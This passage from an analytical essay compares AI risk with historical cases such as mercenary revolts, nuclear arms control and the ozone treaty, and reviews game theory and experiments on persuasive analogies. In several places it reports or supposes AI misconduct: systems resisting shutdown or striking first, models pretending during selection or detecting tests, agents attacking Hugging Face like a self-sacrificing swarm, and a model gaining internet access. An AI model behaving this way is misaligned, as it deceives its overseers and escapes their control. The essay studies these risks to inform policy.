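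Some of the real cases are also less bleak than Miller makes them sound. He warns against trusting AI with important work by giving ten examples of hired helpers who turned on their employers, but in at least three of them the employer won. Carthage defeated its rebellious mercenaries after more than three years of war. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the Ottoman slave soldiers who had bullied his predecessors. The Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023 ended within a day or so, and its leader died two months later. Each employer still had other forces to rely on. That suggests keeping some defences that do not depend on the AI they are meant to restrain, though a superintelligence might defeat those too.

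### Barnett's golden retriever

Beyond his complaint about smallpox, Barnett thinks that people who fear AI generally choose frightening comparisons when gentler ones would fit equally well. For example, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't compare it to raising a golden retriever.

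He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows how an AI could seem friendly and later become dangerous. But it does not show that this is likely, and it leaves listeners with a vivid picture of AI as a hostile creature, which nobody has shown it to be. In 2024, he said he expected companies to shape AI systems to fill human jobs, and customers to want systems they could trust.

The objection applies strongly to Cortés, who crossed an ocean to get rich. His story may show what a hostile AI could achieve, but using him as the example assumes that the AI is hostile.

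Miller would reply that an AI need not be hostile to be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a capable system might seek power and resist being switched off, whatever its developers asked it to do. If so, the moa is a better comparison than Cortés. But this is a theory about how agents behave, and it needs support from experiments on AI. The historical cases can only illustrate it, because they all involve creatures that evolution had already equipped to compete.

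The golden retriever does not fit very well either. Breeders selected gentle dogs over many generations and could see how each one behaved, and no dog could work out what the breeder wanted and pretend. A developer who selects AI models by their test results might be choosing models that are good at pretending. Dogs and chimpanzees are also less intelligent than their owners, so neither can show how a more intelligent companion would treat people.

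Another reply is that Barnett also reasons by analogy. He calls his forecast a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but the extrapolation assumes future AI will resemble today's products in the ways that matter.

Barnett's remedy is to collect every relevant case, including the reassuring ones, and use the result as a starting point. Freitas-Groff tried to do this with animals, earlier inventions, faulty products, governments and known threats to humanity. Depending on how one combines these cases, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 comes out between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling between 5 and 60 per cent. These ranges are too wide to settle the argument and involve many personal judgements. But they suggest that people who compare AI with past events should worry more about losing power to it than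 about being killed by it.

### A prize nobody could own

The distinction between tools and agents also changes what rival states could gain from cooperating. Countries with nuclear weapons have been reluctant to give them up because the weapons are useful to them. Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then persuade other countries to do the same. He thinks that in principle every government should be able to agree.

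If American and Chinese leaders were both sure that nobody can control a superintelligence, neither would gain anything by winning the race to build one. A government that secretly built one would endanger its own people as much as its rival's, so it would lack the usual reason for cheating on an arms treaty. Each government might even welcome foreign inspectors, who could catch a reckless company that its own officials had missed.

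But only governments that share Browne's pessimism about controlling AI have this common interest. A leader who still hopes to control it will be tempted to cheat, and a single country or company that cheats could ruin the agreement for everyone.

Deterrence between states would not be enough. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate if the other chose to attack. A government that loses control of an AI by accident has not chosen to attack anyone, so the threat of retaliation would not have stopped it. Nor would that threat deter the AI itself, which would have no cities to protect. People could threaten to switch it off, but if it wanted to keep running, the threat would give it a reason to hide or to strike first.

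States could still try to deter one another from building superintelligence, but they would need to know when a rival was close. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust that proved the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Even then, some senior American officials did not want to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, governments will probably have no similar evidence of the first superintelligence and will recognise it only gradually.

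The essay also describes a danger that has no close Cold War parallel. Rival armed forces routinely jam each other's sensors and feed each other false information. Doing this to an advanced AI system might damage the safeguards that keep it under its owner's control, and the attacker could be harmed too. Nuclear powers might therefore agree, openly or tacitly, not to interfere with AI systems connected to one another's nuclear forces. This should be easier to accept than a ban on superintelligence, because each side would give up only one way of attacking the other.

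## Whether rivals restrain themselves only after a scare, and whether there is time

People often credit the horror of Hiroshima for the eventual agreements between America and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear weapons. If governments need a similar disaster before they act, they will not control AI until it has killed a great many people, and anyone drafting a treaty now is far too early. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich accepts that nothing has shown people an existential danger from AI the way Hiroshima showed them the danger of nuclear war. But she thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the bomb from spreading.

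### From Hiroshima to Cuba

For 17 years after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly built more bombs. The Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs. The American stockpile grew from about nine weapons in 1946 to more than 25,000 in 1962. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and fear was not the only motive for it. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower also wanted to draw public attention away from the military uses of the atom and to shape the new world order.

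The Cuban missile crisis did lead to limits, though it killed hardly anyone. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On the worst day, 27 October, a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over the island, and American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The leaders also had trouble communicating quickly. Khrushchev's first offer took about 12 hours to reach Washington, and he broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio to save time.

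Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

The treaty came quickly because most of the work was already done. Fallout from tests had alarmed the public since the mid-1950s, and the three governments had been negotiating since 1958. They were stuck on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered three at most. After the Cuban missile crisis, the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so nobody needed inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union then conducted far more tests below ground than they ever had above it. Röhrlich finds across nuclear history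 that governments adopted measures that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

Soviet leaders also concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that they should never again bargain from weakness. They had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 ten years later, when they signed the first agreement to cap them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, 42 years after Hiroshima, was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each country checked that the other had destroyed its share of the nearly 2,700 missiles. This treaty also followed a scare. In November 1983, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons worried Soviet leaders enough that they put some aircraft on alert,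 though historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. But the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks that month, and the talks made progress only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

A scare therefore seems to help if leaders already want a deal and diplomats have already drafted one. Without those conditions, a scare can just as easily lead to more weapons.

### The ozone treaty of 1987

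Governments have also acted before anyone could measure how many people a threat had killed. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that the CFC gases in refrigerators and spray cans would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. By September 1987, 24 countries had signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed without proof that CFCs were causing the thinning, since the research flights that firmly established the link were still under way over Antarctica that month.

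The ozone hole was a scare, so it fits the view that only scares lead rivals to restrain themselves. But the scare came from a measurement above Antarctica, where almost no one lives. If a measurement can be frightening enough, restraint on AI may not require a disaster like Hiroshima, only a finding that most scientists accept and the public can picture.

But the ozone problem was much easier to solve than AI. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them and expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. Most importantly, the United States did not need to trust other countries, because it stood to gain even if it acted alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans $21 billion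 and bring them about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if no other country had joined.

AI does have a substitute of sorts in the models that already exist. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using the current ones, which they have barely begun to exploit. But refrigerators worked about as well with the new coolants, and nobody expected a country to dominate the world by continuing to make CFCs. A government that sticks with last year's AI may fear losing to a rival with this year's.

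### Deterrence and two games

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than it could gain. By the later 1960s both superpowers had missiles in silos and submarines that would survive a surprise attack, so neither could win by striking first. Satellites let each count the other's silos. In 1972 they agreed to limit their defences against missiles so that both would stay vulnerable. Deterrence also depended on luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

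In 1953, Robert Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Kluth recalls that strategists often paired this image with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. The table below applies the game to AI. Each cell shows America's ranking of the outcome, then China's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

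| Prisoner's Dilemma | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

America does better by racing whether China slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

Players who expect to meet again can escape this. Suppose each slows down for as long as the other does, but races forever once the other cheats. If the ranks are treated as points, cheating gains one point now and loses one in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the players expect, on average, less than one more round. Kluth attributes the Cold War's stability to this kind of repetition, when each side expected to face the other for decades. A leader who thinks AI will produce a permanent winner within two or three years expects no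 later rounds, and so has a strong incentive to cheat.

Kluth thinks the game of Chicken fits AI better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The only difference is that the two lowest payoffs are swapped, so a race between both countries that ends in loss of control is worse for each than holding back while the other races.

| Chicken | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows down** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
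| **America races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, a player who is sure that the other will race does better to give way. This gives rivals a reason for restraint that the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks, but it also rewards whoever looks more reckless, and if both players try to look reckless, they may crash. They may also crash by accident. Kluth borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, and adds that with AI the matches are making sparks by themselves.

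Which table a leader faces depends on what he believes about loss of control, and in particular on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is *q* if only the rival races and *p* if both do. A catastrophe costs *C*, a victory for the rival costs *L*, and a race that ends safely in a draw costs nothing. Giving way is then better than racing back if

(*p* − *q*)*C* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

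If one racer brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and two bring 30 per cent, the leader should give way when a catastrophe would be more than four and a half times as bad as the rival's victory. Most people would say that extinction is worse than that. But if a second racer adds no danger, the leader will always prefer to race, however frightened he is. He will therefore stop alone only if he is convinced that haste itself makes AI dangerous.

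A leader who thinks loss of control is unlikely, however many countries race, is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. President Trump seems to think this, since CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi Jinping has taken a more measured tone. But public statements are weak evidence of what either man believes, because a leader playing Chicken would also want to sound unafraid.

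Kluth hopes that the two countries will come to see themselves as playing a third game, Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. If half a stag is worth three rabbits, a hunter should stay whenever his partner has a better than one in three chance of staying. Leaders are playing this game if they think careful development would bring them more than winning a race. Inspectors could then make a deal possible just by giving each side some confidence in the other. Confidence would not be enough in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side wants to race even when it is certain that the other has slowed down.

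### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from racing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, by striking the data centres.

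The threat makes the payoff for racing alone much worse than the 4 shown in the tables above. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed. They propose making it more stable by having governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others inspect those centres.

Critics, including researchers at RAND and MIRI, doubt that the parallel with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see. A state that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act before it exists, based on a guess about how close the rival is. It could wait until it has already lost, or strike so early that it attacks a nuclear power over an ordinary data centre. Sabotage may also only delay the project and persuade the rival to move it underground. Hendrycks has replied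 that Cold War red lines were vague too, that the largest data centres are hard to hide, and that the alternatives are worse.

The objection about timing is the strongest, because nuclear deterrence worked by giving both sides a reason to wait. Submarines let a leader who saw a warning on a screen wait an hour before responding, but a leader who relies on sabotage has to act before the chance passes. The critics' point that governments will misjudge each other's progress is weaker, because it applies with or without the theory. If a state would bomb a rival's data centre anyway, both are better off knowing that in advance.

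### Ferguson's détente without a crisis

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, fears that China will act first, by moving against Taiwan. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the atomic bomb. American companies have AI models that can break into most computer systems, and Chinese companies do not. The longer Beijing waits, the greater the risk of an American cyberattack that it cannot answer. It could respond to that risk by taking political control of the chipmaker TSMC, and it might not need to invade. Ferguson suggests that China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to object. He thinks the world is much closer to this "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" than most experts assume, and he likens it to the Cuban missile crisis.

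The Cuban Missile Crisis came in 1962, about a decade before détente, the first Cold War's period of relaxed tension and arms control. Ferguson wants America and China to reach agreements without going through a crisis first. Under his proposal, AI companies would stop releasing their most dangerous models to the public, and the two governments would use their joint lead to keep such models from everyone else.

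Ferguson has to explain why China would agree to limits while it is behind, when the Soviet Union refused to discuss them until it had caught up. He answers that being behind leaves China open to an American attack, so it needs a deal now. But the Soviet Union was equally vulnerable in the late 1940s, and Stalin built his own bomb instead of agreeing to limits. Ferguson also writes that the Truman administration showed far more restraint than Washington does today, which ought to make Beijing trust an American offer even less.

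China's reaction to a later American proposal suggests the same difficulty. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). China might respond differently to an offer that also loosened export controls, but Amodei wants to keep them.

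### Decades of diplomacy and months of AI progress

Even if China becomes willing to restrain itself, it might do so too late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

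| From | To | Time | Doublings at one every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months | 2 |
| Cuban crisis, October 1962 | Test ban, August 1963 | 9 months | 3 |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 8 |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | IAEA, July 1957 | 12 years | 40 |
| First ozone warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | 44 |
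| Hiroshima, August 1945 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 42 years | 141 |

At that rate, AI that handles 27-hour tasks would handle tasks of about 160 hours, or a working month, by the time diplomats had finished a treaty like the test ban. In the time between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, it would reach nearly 6,000 hours, or about three working years. The longer rows give absurd numbers, because no trend continues through 40 doublings, but they do mean that a treaty as slow as the INF Treaty would come far too late to influence what AI did.

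Ramez Naam disputes the measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI is reliable only for much shorter jobs than the charts imply, and that the gap between the charts and actual use is widening. If he is right, diplomats have more time, though he calls AI's real abilities impressive and doesn't suggest that they have stopped growing.

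By contrast, four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a separate investigation concluded that the company's models had made about two years of normal progress in one year, mostly because AI was helping to build them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence to protect its secrets, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same article quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, but says that most people who fear such things expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

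Anthropic has conceded that the nuclear timetable is too slow. *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 report, says that a meaningful slowdown would require leading developers in several countries to stop together and check on one another. The report cites the INF Treaty as proof that such checks are possible, but adds that "those regimes took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust".

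In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Gordon Goldstein argues that Anthropic was right to issue its warning but understated both the danger and the obstacles. Anthropic had listed four obstacles, including that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Goldstein adds China as a fifth, and perhaps the greatest. No pause is possible without Beijing, yet the word "China" does not appear in the company's discussion of how to manage self-improving AI. He also thinks China is interested in safeguards mainly as a way to blunt the American lead. Amodei's later essays do discuss China, which makes the omission less glaring but does not resolve Goldstein's doubt about China's motives.

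Verification took decades mostly because governments did not want inspectors. Little of the delay was technical, although both sides of this exchange treat the decades as the time that verification needs. The Soviet Union had refused inspections of its missiles since the 1940s. Once Gorbachev changed his mind, negotiators settled the INF Treaty's inspection rules within about two years, and by 1991 the Soviet Union and the United States had destroyed the missiles it banned. The equivalent for AI might be quick to set up if both governments wanted it, and the technical work could start before they do. MIRI's draft allows 120 days for gathering chips into declared sites.

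In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked for roughly this. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the option would exist. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reprints their statement, points out that they did not call for a slowdown itself. If the test ban is any guide, it is sensible to develop such tools while waiting for leaders to become frightened.

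*Quickly, There's No Time*, another post by thezvi, warns against plans that assume there is more than a year left, and against plans that stake everything on 2027 and have no fallback if progress is slower.

### The warning shots of 2026

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger without causing the catastrophe itself. The best candidate so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

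The incident did not change much at first. According to the writer Jasmine Sun in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast about the weeks that followed, people had noticed it by mid-August but were far angrier about data centres. The mood changed in September, after reports that the attack had been worse than anyone thought and after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. People who feared AI agents and people who disliked AI companies were now on the same side. The incident frightened a public that was already looking for a reason to object, somewhat as the Cuban missile crisis helped the campaign against fallout.

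In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California was suing OpenAI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. In a separate case that month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block five companies from developing more advanced models, citing warnings about the technology from the companies' own leaders.

OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Rodriguez describes an earlier pause, when the company suspended its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. She calls this admirable and expensive. Outside testers then found that, about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, but OpenAI released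 it anyway. Rodriguez explains that no company wants to slow down first because every week of delay lets rivals win customers and researchers.

The attack did change Amodei's mind. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he saw little sense in it because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Earlier in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he defended waiting on the more general ground that laws written before a danger takes shape can burden companies with useless rules and miss the real problem. On this view, a scare is useful because lawmakers learn from it what to regulate, as well as becoming willing to do it. He thought that evidence of AI's power to attack computer systems had now opened "a unique window of opportunity".

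By September he wanted to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because it helps to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for its success. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes three steps:

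1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei believes that even one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed his proposal and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had developed. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous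 but asks why the company winning it should help set the pace.

President Trump rejected the idea. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero compares this to President Truman's response to Oppenheimer, a frightened inventor whose government did not share his fear. Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman never wanted to see him again. The comparison is a little generous to Amodei, since Oppenheimer did not own the laboratory and could not have slowed it down by himself.

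In November Amodei did slow his own company slightly. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

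Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of waiting.

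The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. The company had also disclosed the delay to investors in October, before selling shares to the public. The post accepts that the delay is real, since false statements in a prospectus are illegal. Amodei would probably agree that one company's schedule matters little and say this is why he wants a law. The post says he wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. That would be a more serious restraint, at least on American companies.

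Governments have done less than the companies. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the agreement from the Chinese side. The channel came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI channel may be harder to use, because a president can report an AI incident only if a company has noticed it and told him, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the missiles they needed to discuss.

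The channel also didn't limit what either country could build. On the morning the summit began, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In 1963 the test ban came less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. Ten weeks after the Washington summit, America and China had promised to keep humans involved in military decisions but had not agreed to slow AI development.

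## Whether historical comparisons change opinions and decisions

Ferguson, Kluth and Amodei have all used the Cold War or nuclear weapons to argue for a policy on AI, presumably because they expect the comparison to change minds. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested whether comparisons do this, mostly on American students and online volunteers. Political scientists have looked for the same effect in opinion surveys and government papers. The experiments suggest that a comparison can shift public opinion by a few percentage points, but it is much harder to tell whether it influences presidents' decisions.

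### Invented crises and real history

In the classic experiment, reported in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science undergraduates what the United States should do when a dictatorship threatened a small democracy in an imaginary crisis. One version of the crisis contained small reminders of the 1930s, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after President Johnson's secretary of state. These details had no bearing on the right policy, yet students who read the 1930s version were more willing to intervene.

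Experience may not protect people from this mistake. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 football coaches to rate imaginary college players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional. But all of these groups were small. No version of the crisis can have had many more than 20 readers, too few to measure the size of an effect accurately.

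Gilovich hid his comparisons, whereas leaders usually make theirs openly. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) tested open comparisons in three experiments on 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 and the president's response. In one story, China invaded Taiwan and the president responded with force, and some participants also read that he had cited Munich. In another, China built a military base in Panama and he ordered a blockade, with or without citing the Cuban missile crisis. On average, citing history raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect was generally similar for Democrats and Republicans.

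Some of that effect probably came from giving any reason at all, because the president in the control groups gave none. To check this, Blair and colleagues added two more presidents to the Taiwan story, one who trusted his gut and one who cited experts from the Defense and State Departments. The president who cited Munich did better than the one who trusted his gut, but not detectably better than the one who cited experts. Citing history also raised favourable views of the president's own qualities, such as his competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, about twice as much as it raised support for his strategy.

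Two of the comparisons had no significant effect. In a story about Iran's nuclear programme, the president ordered a limited strike and cited either Vietnam or the Philippine–American War to explain why he would not try to overthrow the regime. Blair and colleagues suspect that these comparisons failed because they counted against the option he rejected without supporting the one he chose. Many comparisons for AI have the same weakness. For example, the history of the atomic bomb may convince people that a race is dangerous without giving them a reason to prefer a particular treaty.

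These experiments also didn't include anyone arguing against the president. Someone who hears AI compared to the atomic bomb will probably soon hear it compared to electricity, and the two comparisons may partly offset each other.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiment on metaphor and policy has had a troubled history. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) told 485 students about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but both groups saw the same crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the "beast" readers wanted tougher policing or punishment, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" readers. The rest mostly wanted to deal with causes such as poverty and poor schools. Most students said the figures had influenced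 their answer, and only 15 mentioned the metaphor.

A metaphor for crime makes no claim about the past, as a historical analogy does, but both could influence people by suggesting a remedy that fits the comparison. In a later experiment in the same series, readers of the "beast" version were also more likely to ask for information about police and prisons. That effect disappeared when the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last, which suggests that it had changed how people read the facts that followed. If historical comparisons work in the same way, the first one people encounter has an advantage.

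Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the result. They ran one experiment in Dutch and three in English, and added a version without a metaphor, which called crime a "problem". In the first two experiments, they also asked participants which policies they preferred before reading the text. Reading about rising crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments had only about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect. They also found no effect of the metaphor in the fourth, which had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting a small one.

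Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the answer options, neighbourhood watch schemes, differently. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated the schemes at 59 in 2011, and a new group rated them at 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found a small effect in both their critics' data and their own. They then ran a new experiment without that option, in which people chose between street patrols and better schools.

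| Experiment | People counted | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, first experiment | 455 | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, fourth experiment, first choices | 697 | 53% | 55% | −2 points |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, recounted data from both teams | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, patrols or schools | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |

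The last row is the best evidence that the effect is real, because researchers who reanalyze old data can too easily find what they hoped to find. But the gap is less than half as large as in 2011 and is barely statistically significant. Thibodeau and Boroditsky originally reported that a metaphor could matter more than party allegiance. In the patrols-or-schools experiment, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points.

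### Hitler or Vietnam

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents of a war feared another Vietnam. For the survey *Historical Analogies, Generational Effects, and Attitudes Toward War in the United States*, Schuman and Rieger (1993) collected telephone interviews with adults between October 1990 and February 1991, some before the American bombing began and some after. The resulting article, *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, reports that a person's generation affected which comparison seemed more relevant. Support for the war was strongly related to the choice of comparison but only weakly related to generation.

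The comparisons may still have had an effect despite that weak link. Suppose that living through an earlier war raises the probability that a person chooses a certain comparison by *g*, and that choosing it raises the probability that the person opposes the new war by *s*. Then the older generation's opposition should be only *g* × *s* higher.

A later survey gives a realistic value for *g*. Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, asked 4,068 people in five American states in December 2004 whether the war in Iraq was more like the Second World War or Vietnam. Among both Republicans and Democrats, those who had been alive during the Vietnam War were about 11 points more likely to choose Vietnam than those who were too young to remember it. Even if choosing Vietnam turned half of those extra people against the war, opposition would differ between the generations by only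 five or six points. A survey could easily miss a difference that small, and age also affects people's views in other ways. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period*, which draws on surveys from 1985 to 2010, calls the evidence on attitudes to the two wars with Iraq mixed.

Party mattered far more than age in 2004. Of those who chose one of the two wars, 84 per cent of Democrats but only 41 per cent of Republicans chose Vietnam. Many people had probably already decided what they thought of President George W. Bush's war and picked the comparison to match. Still, the difference between generations within each party suggests that experience also had some influence.

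People who accept a comparison also tend to extend it to the other people and countries involved. Spellman and Holyoak's *If Saddam is Hitler then Who is George Bush?* found in a survey and an experiment that people strongly prefer a consistent set of roles. If they see Saddam as Hitler, they look for matching roles for Bush, America and Kuwait. The Second World War offers two such sets of roles for AI. MIRI casts superintelligence as Hitler, so China can be the Soviet Union, an unpleasant ally. Supporters of an AI race cast China as Germany and AI as the atomic bomb. Someone who has settled on one set may find it hard to take the other seriously.

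### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement often complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

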